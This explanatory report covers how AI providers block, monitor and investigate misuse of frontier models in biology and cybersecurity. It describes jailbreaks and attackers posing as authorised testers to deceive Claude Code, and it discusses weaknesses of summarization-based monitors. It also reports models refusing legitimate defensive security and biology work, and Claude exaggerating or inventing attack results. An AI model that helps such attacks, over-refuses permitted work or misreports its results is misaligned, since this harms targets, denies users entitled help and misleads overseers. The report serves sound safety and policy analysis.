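Anthropic argued that dangerous and beneficial biology often involve the same steps. Making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, scientists isolated components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

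Anthropic added a safety margin, a band of requests that it blocks even though they are very likely benign. A wide margin lets fewer harmful requests through and gives some protection against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that a minor jailbreak may unlock only requests inside the margin, not the dangerous ones beyond it. For cybersecurity, Anthropic made Fable 5's margin much larger than in any earlier launch.

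Two facts make the breadth of the biology block easier to defend. Anthropic's alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months while it refined the classifier, so biologists would not have had Fable 5 sooner. And a flagged request goes to a less capable model, which usually harms an honest user far less than a ban. If this fallback did 5 units of harm to a legitimate user and prevented the whole loss of 200 from abuse, it would be better than doing nothing whenever the chance of abuse was above about 2.4%. For a ban, the threshold was 33%. But the harm is only this small if the weaker model can do the job, and a researcher who needs Fable 5's abilities loses much more.

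Anthropic's August update cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's own tests. Anthropic rewrote the rules for what the biology classifier should block, consulted internal and external experts, and retrained the classifier on new data. People can now get more help with interpreting lab results, understanding symptoms and studying biology, as can clinicians with their work. The update did much less for research biologists. Virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger fallbacks, and in its help page for Fable 5 and 5.1, Anthropic advised against using either model for professional biology research or drug development.

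The 85% is the drop in biology fallbacks, not a measured false positive rate. Suppose there had been 1,000 biology fallbacks, 10 of them for dangerous requests, and the update left 150. If the classifier still caught all 10 dangerous requests, 140 of the 150 remaining fallbacks, or 93%, would be mistakes. If it now missed five of the 10 and the total was still 150, the drop would also be 85%.

Anthropic also counts a false positive only when the classifier fires on content outside the subjects it is meant to cover. Virology is one of those subjects, so when an honest virologist's request triggers a fallback, the classifier has worked as intended. Anthropic could therefore report a false positive rate of zero even if the classifier blocked every legitimate virologist.

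### What researchers have lost

The best-documented case comes from computer security. In July 2026 an autonomous system of AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The company's anomaly detection, which uses a language model to sort real signals from noise, flagged the intrusion. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that staff asked commercial models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. Fortune (2026) identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

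Hugging Face's team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own hardware. The analysis then took hours instead of the usual days, and it sent no stolen credentials outside the company. Hugging Face did not say how long the refusals had delayed it, and added that it was not arguing against safety measures on hosted models. The attacker faced no such refusals, and according to Fortune, OpenAI later acknowledged that its own models had driven the intrusion.

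This was a mistake even by Anthropic's narrower definition. In a post on what Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers should and should not block, Anthropic listed log analysis and incident response as benign uses.

In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) measured how often models refuse such work. They used 2,390 prompts from a US competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers, so every request was legitimate. Three models refused 12.2% of them overall. The rate was 19.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 10.2% for GPT-4o and 6.6% for Llama 3.3. Refusal rates were highest for some of the most useful tasks, at 43.8% for system hardening (closing off ways into a computer) and 34.3% for malware analysis. The models refused no requests for log analysis.

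Models refused 21.8% of prompts that mentioned the user's authority to do the work, such as being on the defending team, and 11.6% of the others. When Campbell and colleagues removed these explanations from the same requests, refusals fell to 13.7%. This suggests that the explanations themselves caused some of the refusals, and that the gap only partly reflects people explaining themselves more when a request sounds dangerous. Attackers often pretend to be authorised, so the models may have learned to treat such claims as a sign of abuse.

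All three models are from 2024, so the percentages are out of date. The percentages include vague answers as well as outright refusals, and they measure the models' own behaviour, not a separate monitoring system. The study is still useful because it started from work known to be legitimate, which few tests of safeguards do.

Most of the other evidence is individual complaints, and nobody independent has checked what the users asked for. *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, published by The Register in June 2026, includes a complaint from Mike Famulare of the Institute for Disease Modeling, which simulates how infections spread. Fortune (2026) reported AI researcher Behnam Neyshabur's complaint about lost work on cancer and Alzheimer's disease. Both complaints came in the first days after Fable 5's launch, before the August update.

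Programmers describe smaller interruptions. In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), an engineer asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, for easy security improvements to their own product. Claude Code found a flaw that needed only a one-line fix, but then the safeguards stopped it. The engineer could have applied for an exemption, but objected to waiting several business days, handing over a passport or ID card, and giving up any exemption from data retention.

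*I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (Helton, 2026) describes both kinds of error happening to one customer, Helton himself, who tests companies' defences by attacking them. Claude Code blocked him when he asked about settings for git hooks, which are scripts that run automatically when a programmer does something like save a change to a project. A few days later, Anthropic approved him for security work that excluded tasks such as writing ransomware, but he then got Claude Code to write ransomware.

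People who study how to exploit software flaws have similar complaints. OODA Loop's *How AI guardrails are impeding the work of offensive cybersecurity researchers*, which summarises TechCrunch reporting, says that guardrails hinder them as well as ordinary network defenders. TechTarget's *Security vendors turn to multi-model, open AI to bypass guardrails* (2026) reports that refusals are pushing security companies to use several models at once and run open-weight ones themselves. SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) carried an unverified claim that a Chinese model, Kimi K3, had fixed 15 bugs after American models refused.

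The documented case and the complaints show that the safeguards stop real defensive work, but not how often this happens or how many break-ins or deaths the lost work would have prevented. There is especially little evidence on medicine, because the harm would take years to appear.

### The argument from catastrophic loss

The argument for broad blocking is that the worst result of missed abuse is far worse than the worst result of a false alarm. A researcher who gets a weaker answer loses time, but can often make up the time when the classifier improves. An engineered epidemic could kill people in countries where nobody had used the model, and the provider could not reverse it.

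The danger also grows with the model's ability. Anthropic says that Fable 5 can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks, and that its tests show the model could give a malicious user capabilities unavailable elsewhere. The company cites US intelligence agencies, which think several states probably have active offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. People with fewer resources may benefit even more. Harvard's Belfer Center considers the most immediate risk to be that AI makes misuse easier by helping people search the literature and troubleshoot laboratory work.

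Waiting for proof of abuse would mean waiting until someone had succeeded. Anthropic took the same view in 2025, when it added protections against weapons-related help to Claude Opus 4. It called this a precaution prompted by the model's improved results in the company's tests.

There is much better evidence of harm from computer crime. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes attackers who used Claude and were suspected of links to ShinyHunters, a group known for data theft and extortion. They reached an airline's systems that held tens of millions of passenger records. In another break-in, they went from one stolen developer token to full control of a company's cloud environment in about three hours. These attackers and the others in the report used Claude models weaker than Fable 5. The only case involving Fable or the closely related Mythos models was an attempt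 at distillation, copying a model's abilities by training another on its outputs. The lack of other cases could mean that Fable 5's safeguards worked or that Anthropic missed some abuse, but the attacks with weaker models suggest what the safeguards are there to prevent.

The same report covers biology accounts that Anthropic banned without knowing whether their owners meant any harm. Volz, in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, writes that the company could not tell whether the research was legitimate, because the same work can lead to a vaccine or a dangerous pathogen. McPhillips, in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, reports about 35 concerning research efforts in 30 days. Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* quotes the company as describing the people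 involved as "working scientists" and adding, "We do not assert that they intended harm."

If the loss from missed abuse is large enough, the expected-cost rule supports such bans even if most of the scientists were innocent. The users in Anthropic's case studies had also evaded Claude's country restrictions and disguised the purpose of their work, which makes them considerably more suspicious than users who are merely unusual. However, some honest scientists in blocked countries would also hide their location and purpose.

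The size of the loss has to be estimated. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* tries to estimate risk from the results of capability tests, using historical cases, expert judgement and the frequency of comparable events. It notes that experts disagree widely about how seriously to take such threats, especially from people acting alone. An estimate like this is far better than an arbitrary 1,000,000, but a provider should still check whether its decision would change if the estimate were ten times too high.

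### The June 2026 restrictions

Three days after Fable 5's release, the US government applied export controls to it and to Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards. The controls required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic couldn't reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day, after a suspension of nearly three weeks.

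Fortune (2026) reported that the administration feared hostile actors would jailbreak the models. Researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. If officials believed this exposed the model's full hacking abilities, stopping everyone while they checked was a reasonable precaution. Mythos 5 was, by Anthropic's own account, better at finding and exploiting flaws than all but the most skilled human experts, and an attacker could do great damage in a few weeks.

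The jailbreak revealed very little. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. The company had an obvious interest in that result, but outside experts broadly agreed. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* quotes Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, who had spoken to technical staff involved and said the findings did not appear unique to Anthropic's models. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and had seen a copy of the findings, said the prompts were designed for defensive work.

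Nearly 150 security leaders signed a letter Stamos organised against the restrictions. They worried that AI companies, to avoid provoking the government, would remove abilities that defenders rely on. Something like this happened on a small scale when Anthropic trained a new classifier. It blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but Anthropic acknowledged that it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The controls had made a missed jailbreak very damaging to the company, while the extra false alarms mostly hurt programmers. Fines for missed money laundering affect banks in much the same way.

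### Lost defence and lost medicine

Critics of broad blocking argue that it mostly restrains defenders. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, points out that defenders far outnumber attackers, control the software under attack, and can fix flaws before releasing it. He thinks attackers will avoid commercial models, where dedicated teams watch for them, and use open-weight models that are only a few months behind. He would make the strongest security abilities widely available, with monitoring and a rapid response to abuse.

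His prediction about attackers was partly wrong. Anthropic's report describes a Russian espionage group and the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates running operations with Claude despite the monitoring. But his argument that defenders have more to gain doesn't depend on that prediction, and his proposal would make good monitoring even more important.

Some critics doubt the biological threat itself. The pseudonymous blogger Cremieux, in *Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone*, accuses Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of misunderstanding basic biology, and argues that people who make such mistakes are unlikely to have a coherent idea of the risks. That criticism is a reason to have better-qualified people check the threat assessment, but it doesn't show that the risk is small.

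A stronger reply is that medicine has extreme outcomes too. In the example with a loss of 1,000,000, every wrongful ban caused a loss of 100. If one wrongful ban in 1,000 instead stopped work worth 1,000,000, such as a treatment that would have saved many lives, the average loss from a wrongful ban would rise to about 1,100, and the threshold for banning would rise from 0.02% to about 0.22%. A provider that counts unlikely catastrophes should count unlikely cures in the same way. A lost cure may be easier to recover from than a catastrophe, since another laboratory may find it later, but people will die during the delay.

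### What people can get elsewhere

Blocking an abuser prevents only the harm they could not do with another tool. If the abuser would still cause 95% of the 1,000,000 loss by switching to an open-weight model, blocking prevents only 50,000. With the other costs unchanged, banning then becomes the cheapest option when the probability of abuse is above about 0.4%, instead of 0.02%. The investor David Sacks made a similar point after the Hugging Face break-in, arguing that there is nothing to gain from stopping other models from doing what Chinese models do freely.

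Honest users can switch too, as Hugging Face did. If switching also reduced the cost of a wrongful ban by 95%, from 100 to 5, the threshold would fall back to about 0.01%. So other models are a reason for looser rules only if abusers can switch to them more easily than honest users can. In computer security they often can, because a criminal can use any model, while an employee may have to use the one the company has approved. Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research arm, says that most security teams can't realistically run a frontier-class model themselves, and advises them to track how often their models refuse. Cisco sells security products, so it has an interest in the subject.

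The argument is weaker for the most advanced biology. If Anthropic is right that Fable 5 offers help nobody can get elsewhere, blocking a malicious user prevents most of the harm. But blocking an honest researcher also denies them help they can't get elsewhere, so the dispute is hardest to settle there. The case for blocking is weak for software flaws that many models can find. Anthropic largely accepts this, and says it aims to stop Fable 5 only from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot. Yet it blocks a large fraction of low-risk security requests as part of the safety margin.

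What is available elsewhere also changes over time. Anthropic cites Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw that month would have been dangerous. Today every scanner detects it, so the same jailbreak would give an attacker nothing new. A block that a provider could justify at launch may therefore stop mostly honest users a few months later, once rival models have the same capabilities.

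## How to investigate an unusual account

To choose the best action, a provider needs to know how likely it is that an account is abusive, and an alert gives only a rough estimate. In the running example, an account that both tests have flagged has a 26% chance of being abusive. An investigator looks for evidence that raises or lowers this probability enough for the provider to act.

### Five steps from an alert to a finding

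1. Group the alerts that share a cause. If 300 laboratories set off the detector in the week after a new research tool comes out, an analyst can examine the tool once instead of 300 times. The analyst should then rescore the accounts without the tool's effect, because one of the 300 may still be doing something else.
2. Rank the cases by possible harm as well as by strangeness.
3. Gather context, such as the account's earlier use, linked accounts, payment and connection data, and public information about the user's employer.
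4. Write down one legitimate explanation and one abusive one. Each has to be specific enough that evidence could show it to be wrong. "A diagnostics laboratory has automated a search that it used to do by hand" meets that standard, and "research" doesn't.
5. Look for evidence that fits one explanation much better than the other.

The laboratory account that ran agents on virus sequences overnight would show heavy token use, odd hours and a worrying subject whether its work was legitimate or abusive, so these signs don't help an investigator decide between the two. The investigator can learn more by checking whether the laboratory exists, whether an institution pays its bills, and whether its other conversations are about developing a test.

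The analyst should also decide in advance what evidence would clear the account. Someone who decides afterwards can find almost anything suspicious. They may think a user's explanation is rehearsed if it is detailed, or evasive if it is short.

### Ranking the 2,720 cases

The two tests left about 2,720 accounts, 720 of them abusive. Suppose the team has time to fully investigate 272 of them, a tenth of the total, and always reaches the right answer. The accounts do three kinds of work, all equally unusual. An abuser left alone causes a loss of 10,000 units in the first kind, 100 in the second and 1 in the third.

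| Kind of work | Accounts in the queue (abusive) | Investigated when ranked by unusualness alone (abusers found) | Investigated when ranked by unusualness and harm (abusers found) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology that could contribute to a weapon | 100 (10) | 10 (1) | 100 (10) |
| Hacking and payments | 500 (110) | 50 (11) | 172 (38) |
| Bulk messaging and everything else | 2,120 (600) | 212 (60) | 0 (0) |
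| Total | 2,720 (720) | 272 (72) | 272 (48) |
| Loss prevented | | 11,160 | 103,800 |

Adding harm to the ranking finds fewer abusers but prevents about nine times as much loss. Precision, the share of investigations that find abuse, falls from 26% to 18%, so a manager who judged the team by it would choose the worse ranking. Investigators can still use unusualness to choose which 172 of the 500 hacking and payments accounts to examine.

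The drawback of this improvement is that analysts investigate all 90 honest biologists instead of nine. That is a good reason to start with data the provider already holds and leave anything that interrupts a customer's work until later.

The second ranking also leaves 600 minor abusers uninvestigated, but investigators can address many of them by grouping related accounts. If the 600 belong to 12 schemes of 50 accounts each, 12 investigations could cover them all.

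Someone has to find out what each account is doing before ranking the accounts by harm. At five minutes per account, this queue would take one analyst 227 hours, or nearly six working weeks. A model can do most of this first reading.

### Summarising the summaries

Anthropic developed a method for investigating unusual accounts when it released a model that could operate a computer. One request to click a button may be part of testing a website, but thousands of them may come from a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. A classifier that judges each exchange separately would classify each click as harmless.

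*Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-stage method. First, a model summarises each exchange, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images, in a few hundred tokens covering the user's intent, any real-world results, and details such as the language. A model then reads hundreds of these summaries in a single prompt, usually all from one user, and writes a report on the overall pattern. The report breaks down the kinds of use, analyses possible harms and cites representative exchanges so that a person can check its claims against the originals.

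The instructions also define levels of harm, with examples, and the model assigns one. Analysts use that level to decide what to read. The model can also flag harms the instructions don't mention, as it did with attempts to buy ingredients and components for explosives. This makes the method useful for unfamiliar abuse, although it still depends on the model detecting the harm.

Anthropic's staff compared a sample of first-stage summaries with the original exchanges. They judged 96% accurate enough and 98% complete enough to decide whether the use was harmful. That is good for triage, but an account with 300 exchanges would still have about 12 summaries that weren't accurate enough, and one of them could cover the exchange that matters.

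Sumers and colleagues found the second-stage reports harder to test because they contain more inference. Reviewers read the report first. If they agreed that it suggested a violation, they read the cited exchanges and a random sample of others, in case the model had cited only exchanges that supported its conclusion. But reviewers who followed these steps would not have read the exchanges behind a report that suggested no violation, so the check is much better at catching false alarms than missed abuse.

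*Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (2025) independently tested the method on malicious computer tasks. Monitors built on language models typically caught 65 to 85% of these tasks. Hierarchical summarization improved on monitors that also read the agent's reasoning, and the gain was larger with the newer of the two models tested. Because the measure covers only malicious tasks, it doesn't show how often the monitors would flag harmless ones. One task was to copy photographs to another folder, which could be a backup or preparation for stealing them. A monitor given only the commands classified the task as harmless, while a monitor also given the instruction to work "stealthily" did not. Few real abusers would write that instruction.

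Summaries can also omit the fact that would decide a case. *Hodoscope* (2026), a system for monitoring AI agents, uses a model to describe each action in about ten words and the likely motive in about ten more. Its prompt requires generic phrasing, so that the same action in different software projects gets nearly the same description and is easy to group. But an agent testing passwords on its user's own server could then get the same description as one testing them on a stranger's server.

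Investigators need summaries that keep names, targets and dates, and that separate claims from facts. For example, a summary should say "the user tested a network and said it belonged to a client" rather than "the user tested a client's network", which presents the user's claim as fact.

### How far each kind of evidence shifts the odds

Like an alert, a piece of evidence multiplies the odds of abuse by the share of abusive accounts that show it divided by the share of legitimate accounts that show it. The table starts from the 26% chance of abuse in the running example, or odds of 720 to 2,000. The multipliers are rough judgements made up for illustration.

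| Evidence | Multiplies the odds by | 26% becomes | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user says the work is for defence or medicine | 0.9 | 24% | Abusers say so too |
| A system's owner confirms hiring the user to test it | 0.02 | 0.7% | The user may do more than the owner agreed to |
| The user is attacking a real system, not a practice one | 2 | 42% | Companies hire testers to attack real systems |
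| The system's owner denies giving permission | 50 | 95% | The person who answers may not know about the test |
| Several accounts share a card or a network | 2 | 42% | Colleagues often share both |
| Supposedly unrelated accounts follow the same script | 10 | 78% | They may be following a course or a tutorial |
| The user connects through a VPN | 1.5 | 35% | Many people and employers use one for privacy |
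| The user describes the work differently to different people | 10 | 78% | Some of it may be confidential |
| A military or state institute will do the work | 2 | 42% | Such institutes also develop vaccines |
| An institution confirms both the user and the project | 0.1 | 3.5% | The institution itself may have harmful aims |

Permission from a system's owner is the best evidence of innocence in security work, if the provider gets it directly from the owner. A document that the user uploads is much weaker evidence because it can be forged. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes fraudsters who posed as lawyers and used ChatGPT to make fake bar association cards and attorney registration records.

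Genuine permission also has limits. One suspected ShinyHunters affiliate in Anthropic's threat report claimed to have earned legitimate rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two companies that the same attacker had broken into and extorted. If the claim is true, an investigator checking the payments would have found them real, but reward programmes only let people look for flaws and report them, not steal data.

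Links between accounts can show an investigator where to look, but not what each account was used for. Anthropic found nine accounts belonging to a freelance team in Russia that was building software for armed drones, and the team had used eight of them only for ordinary freelance work. An analyst who reviewed one of those eight would have found nothing wrong, while one who started from the ninth might have wrongly assumed that all nine were used for weapons work. When OpenAI found signs in common between two influence campaigns, it said the overlap was not enough to establish a connection.

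Hiding from everybody is weak evidence of abuse, because people have many reasons to want privacy, but telling different people different things is much stronger evidence. In another of Anthropic's cases, a buyer in Russia wrote to suppliers on behalf of an unnamed research organisation, but in briefings to a director described the arrangement as a way around European trade controls. Each request to Claude for a price enquiry or supplier search looked routine, but the briefings made the purpose clear.

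Several pieces of evidence can come from one fact, like the overlapping features in an anomaly score. Suppose that using a VPN, buying the account from a reseller and giving a false name each triple the odds. Multiplying all three together raises the 26% to 91%. But a person in a country where the provider offers no service may need all three just to get access. If that explains all three, the odds should triple only once, which gives 52%. Evidence behind the original alert shouldn't be counted again either. If the second test flagged the account for sharing a payment card, the 26% already includes that evidence.

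### Attackers who posed as security testers

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a well-known case of users lying about their purpose. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its programming agent, Claude Code, to break into organisations. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsored the group. The operators claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and convinced Claude that it was helping with defensive tests.

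Nearly everything an analyst would have seen in one session fitted this story. The operators' software split the attacks into small technical jobs that each looked legitimate on its own. The tools were overwhelmingly standard open-source ones that honest testers also use.

A stated purpose is weak evidence because anyone can give one. If 70% of honest testers and 60% of attackers say they are doing defensive work, that explanation multiplies the odds of abuse by 60/70, or about 0.86. This lowers a 26% probability of abuse to only about 23%. The explanation is still useful because it contains details an investigator can check, such as the client's name.

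The activity as a whole was much harder to explain as testing. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Claude took data from some of them and sorted it by intelligence value. It also created a hidden account so the operators could return later, and Anthropic found signs that they had passed their access to other teams. A hired tester may copy a few records to prove a flaw is real, but normally has no reason to sort a client's secrets or share the access with others.

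Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained. At the attack's peak, Claude was making several requests a second and doing 80 to 90% of the work without human help. Such activity was extraordinary in 2025, but it is weaker evidence of abuse now that honest customers run agents for hours.

The investigation took ten days, and Anthropic banned accounts as it found them. It could confirm only a handful of successful break-ins among the roughly 30 targets. Claude often exaggerated its results to the attackers and sometimes made them up, for example by reporting passwords that did not work. An investigator therefore has to check whether a password theft reported in a log actually happened. Anthropic's team also used Claude to analyse the huge amount of data, and that analysis needs the same checking.

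In a case like this, an investigator could ask the target whether it had commissioned a test. Companies sometimes keep tests secret from most of their staff, so the investigator should ask whoever is in charge of security. Asking does little harm to an honest tester, because the client already knows about the work.

### Checking claims outside the log

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) acknowledges that misuse monitoring is still a young field. It cites cybersecurity, content moderation and financial crime prevention as more mature models, all of which combine automated tools with human investigators. OpenAI's team of analysts, investigators and security engineers uses the company's own technology alongside traditional investigative methods.

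Much of their published work compares what users claim with what outsiders can see. The fraudsters posing as lawyers invented at least six firms. OpenAI found no evidence that the firms were licensed to practise law, and some of their street addresses did not appear to exist. The fraudsters also told clients to contact their lawyers through messaging apps. A real small firm might have a poor website or an out-of-date address, but it would have a licence.

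Language and working hours can suggest where somebody is. One group of ChatGPT users wrote emails as employees of a Hong Kong consultancy, but typed their prompts in the simplified Chinese characters typical of mainland China. They were active mostly during mainland business hours and connected through VPNs. OpenAI concluded that they probably worked from the mainland. These clues concern only location, and many honest people in Hong Kong use simplified characters. The reason for concern was the work itself, which included requests for the locations of US government buildings and for help with face-swapping software.

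People often reveal most about their purpose when they aren't trying to persuade the model of anything. Some workers at a scam operation in Cambodia asked ChatGPT for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer". OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes users who had ChatGPT polish their internal work reports, which showed how they thought about keeping their operation hidden. Like the Russian buyer's briefings, these reports are better evidence of purpose than an explanation written to get past a refusal.

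OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) shows how investigators can use evidence from outside the log. Users in Russia were promoting an institute that claimed to be in Israel and listed famous scholars among its experts. The institute had not used ChatGPT to write its articles, so the log contained little about them. Investigators checked 36 articles from its website and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere, some with the wrong author's name. They also found signs that a few real people in Israel had represented the institute at conferences. Investigators can reach a firm conclusion about some people in a case and leave the role of others open, as OpenAI did when it said that it could not determine how these people were connected to the users in Russia.

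These reports cover only accounts that the companies banned, so they show how investigators confirm abuse but not how often the same methods lead them to clear honest customers.

### Five biology cases

The hardest published cases are the five biology cases in Anthropic's September 2026 threat report. Anthropic described the cases in the report as the most notable and novel activity it had found, so the evidence in a typical case is probably weaker.

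| Case | What raised concern | What also fits honest research |
|---|---|---|
| Grant application for virus research | A military institute would do the work, and the request was linked to a platform that evaded Anthropic's regional blocks | Similar research could improve vaccines and treatments |
| Several weeks of planning virus experiments | The work could make a dangerous virus a greater threat to people, and the researcher hid their location and identity | The results could help scientists spot natural strains early, and the institution seemed credible |
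| Grant application drafted in about an hour | The account was a relay reselling access to more than a dozen customers | The project aimed to weaken a virus |
| Drug design based on venoms | The project had state support and involved toxins related to ones under export control | The stated aim was new painkillers and other medicines |
| Redesign of toxins | The researcher told Claude to keep descriptions vague in progress reports | The aims were largely therapeutic, and scientists often keep unpublished work confidential |

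The first case shows how an investigation can grow. Anthropic could have closed the case because its classifier had blocked every exchange about the grant application. It kept investigating because of the military institute, and found a platform serving dozens of life scientists. The platform used zero data retention, but its developers also used Claude through accounts without it, and discussed researchers who were sensitive to being blocked. The developers had built a feature that used another company's model for requests Claude would refuse.

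The developers told Claude that this feature was a remedy for excessive refusals, which are a real problem for honest biologists. Later documents from the virus project emphasised that the changes removed abilities from the virus instead of adding them. That may be accurate, or it may be more careful wording by people who knew what had triggered the block. Anthropic inferred from the documents only that the project had gone beyond a funding proposal.

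Anthropic's evidence is strong on some points and weak on others. It most strongly supports the claim that users broke the access rules. NBC News, quoted by Common Dreams, reported that Anthropic suspected that every case involved a link to a government or military in a banned country, deliberate steps to hide location and identity, or both. The conversations are also good evidence that the research had both harmful and beneficial uses.

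How much Claude helped varied by case. In the second, the classifiers had restricted the researcher to Anthropic's weakest models, and the company judged the help limited and mainly clerical. In the third, a stronger model drafted the whole application, including the main hypothesis and experimental design. The classifiers did not block it because the project was explicitly about weakening the virus.

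The evidence did not establish that anyone meant to make a weapon, and Anthropic did not claim otherwise. Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, told Volz about the first case, "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised." Anthropic attributed the bans in the two toxin cases to evasion of its regional rules. Its biology classifier had let most of the work through by design, because it is meant to keep novices from making known weapons.

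Others went further than Anthropic. Engadget wrote that scientists were using the models "to create potential biological weapons". Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense who reviewed the report before its release, called the users "state-sponsored biological weapons developers". The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter* advised readers neither to dismiss the findings nor to overreact, but also treated them as clear evidence that people try to misuse AI. The biology cases support that claim if misuse means breaking the provider's rules, but not if it means trying to cause harm.

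Anthropic cites the Soviet Union's Biopreparat as an example of how honest scientists might be part of a weapons programme. It employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive work because nobody had told them the programme's goal. If investigators count signs of deception against a scientist but give no weight to sincere belief in a medical purpose, almost nothing in the log can clear the scientist. The provider would then need evidence about the institution, such as whether outsiders can inspect it and whether it publishes its results.

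### Whether location and affiliation are fair signals

Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with what it called adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts. McPhillips's news story described them as concerning, but Anthropic called most of them ordinary civilian science and said only some had notable potential for harmful use.

If a provider had flagged all 35 for their affiliation alone, most of the flags (at least 18) would have been on ordinary science. The rest would have been on research that could do harm but was not necessarily meant to. Anthropic did not report a similar search of universities or military laboratories in countries it serves, so its search can't show whether such research is more common at the institutions it covered.

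Affiliation may still be informative, because some governments probably do have biological weapons programmes. But even if weapons projects are much more common in one country than in others, nearly all projects there can be innocent. Suppose 1 in 10,000 projects of this kind is for a weapon in most countries, and 1 in 1,000 in a particular country. A project in that country is ten times as likely to be for a weapon, but 999 of every 1,000 there are not.

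The kind of institution and the kind of work together are more informative than the country. In the first case, Klein was concerned that a military institution was doing research that could make a virus more dangerous. A provider applying that standard fairly would be just as concerned about the same work at a military institute in a country it serves. Armies everywhere study infectious diseases to protect their soldiers, so the combination justifies further investigation but doesn't establish abuse.

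A user who evades Anthropic's regional rules has broken them whatever the research is for, so it is fair to enforce them. But the evasion doesn't show that the research is harmful, because honest scientists in blocked countries also have to hide their location. The way an account connects to Claude can also reveal very little about the people using it. In the third case, more than a dozen unrelated customers shared one relay.

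A provider should record separately whether a user broke an access rule and whether the user was probably trying to do harm. Combining the two findings would distort its statistics. If it banned 20 biologists for their location and had good evidence of harmful intent against only one, it could report 20 correct alerts for breaking access rules but only one for harmful biology. Combining the findings would also be unfair to the other 19, especially if the provider shared their details with other companies or governments.

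If a provider acts on weak evidence of intent because the possible loss is enormous, it should say so and not overstate the evidence. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) quotes Anthropic's conclusion that access to such material will require "account and institutional signals to verify user legitimacy".

### When to bring in an outside expert

An analyst needs outside help when telling legitimate use from abuse depends on a technical point that nobody on the team can judge. An experienced virologist may see at once that a step is routine in developing a vaccine, or that the stated purpose doesn't require it. A specialist in industrial control systems can judge whether a test resembles normal maintenance. For claims about a foreign institute, the right expert may be someone who reads the language and knows how research funding works there.

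In the running example, analysts might clear 70 of the 100 biology accounts by confirming the users' institutions and projects. An expert who spent three hours on each of the other 30 would need 90 hours. That is a modest amount of time when one missed case could do more harm than any other in the queue, but spending three hours on a spam account would make little sense.

The expert often doesn't need to know who the user is. An analyst can remove names and describe the methods, or show the expert summaries first and the original conversations only where the wording matters. Anthropic has been introducing hierarchical summarization for high-risk subjects partly to help specialists review patterns of use. In the nuclear case, government experts contributed a list of warning signs without seeing customers' conversations.

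How the analyst presents the case affects the expert's answer. Weber and Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who has directed the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, read Anthropic's biology cases before publication, but the report covered accounts the company had already banned. An expert who sees only suspicious cases, along with the provider's conclusion, may easily agree with it. A better test is to give the expert both explanations and mix in a few ordinary projects from the same field without saying which they are. If the expert finds those just as worrying, the concern is about the field rather than the account.

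## How to respond without stopping legitimate work

Many investigations end with only a rough idea of how likely abuse is, but the provider still has to decide what to do about the account. It has several options between ignoring the alert and banning the customer, and most of them do little harm to an innocent user.

### Eight responses, from mildest to most severe

| Response | Evidence it should require | How to reverse it | How it fails |
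|---|---|---|---|
| Log the alert | A high anomaly score | Delete the entry after a set time | Later analysts treat old entries as proof |
| Watch the account | A high score and a subject where abuse could do serious harm | Stop on a fixed date | The harm happens while analysts watch |
| Ask the customer | Two explanations that an answer could help tell apart | Close the question and record the answer | Abusers prepare good answers, and honest users may have secrets to keep |
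| Limit one capability | Signs that this capability could do harm in this account | Turn it back on | The whole project depends on that capability |
| Fall back to a weaker model | A request in a dangerous category | Run the request again on the stronger model | The weaker model makes mistakes, or is still good enough for an abuser |
| Suspend the account | Strong signs of serious harm, or of a stolen account | Restore access and saved work | Nobody reviews the case, so the suspension becomes a ban |
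| Ban the customer | A reviewed finding of serious rule-breaking or harm | Reopen the account | Abusers open new accounts, while honest users lose their work |
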